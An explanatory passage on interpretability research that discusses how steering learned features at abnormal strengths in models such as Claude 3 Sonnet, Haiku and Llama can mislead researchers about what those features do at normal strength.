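In a well-known steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times the highest strength they had observed. When they asked the model about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can bring the bridge into the model's output, which supports the feature's name. But text about the bridge does not normally make the model claim to be the bridge, so the result doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strength. It also can't show whether the feature has the same effect in an English guidebook as in a Russian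 encyclopedia.

A strong intervention can work through features that the researchers did not intend to change. Suppose feature A normally has strength 5, and feature B becomes active when its input exceeds 1. If the dot product between A's decoder vector and B's template is 0.1, A normally contributes 0.5, which is not enough to activate B on its own. At six times its normal strength, A contributes 3 and activates B. The output may then change because of a feature that the original text would not have activated. Negative strengths, such as the −5 in the antonym experiment, are also outside the normal range, since features of this kind are either inactive or positive.

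Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and added those for California at twice their normal strength, it answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Features for China needed eight times their normal strength to produce "Beijing", and the probability was only 66%. The researchers suggest that China needed more strength because places other than US states fit less naturally into the calculation. Arora and colleagues also changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions of this kind using small sets of neurons, so changing the answers does not depend on using learned features.

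Researchers can also check what a feature does by varying its strength. Nguyen and colleagues found a translation feature whose effect usually peaked at two to three times its normal strength, then levelled off or reversed. A benefit at moderate strength is easier to connect to the feature's ordinary role than one that appears only at extreme strength.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Copying whole activations switched a model's output to English, but the language-related features that Qian and Scherrer tested did not, even at four times their normal strength and with a much larger dictionary. The top features captured the switching direction least well at the layer where copying whole activations worked. So the model used information that those features did not capture, and their failure did not mean that the layer had no role in choosing the language. In Haiku, swapping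 early language features did change the output language, but that test used another kind of dictionary, stronger changes and a one-word answer.

The most convincing evidence that a feature does the same work in two inputs would be an intervention that keeps the feature within its normal range and has the predicted effect in both, while intervening on comparable features does not. The citation experiment comes close, because the replacement feature changed the last digit of the year when set to its normal strength. The antonym experiment covers more languages and shows that the same features can change the operation in all of them, but it doesn't show how much those features contribute when the model answers normally.
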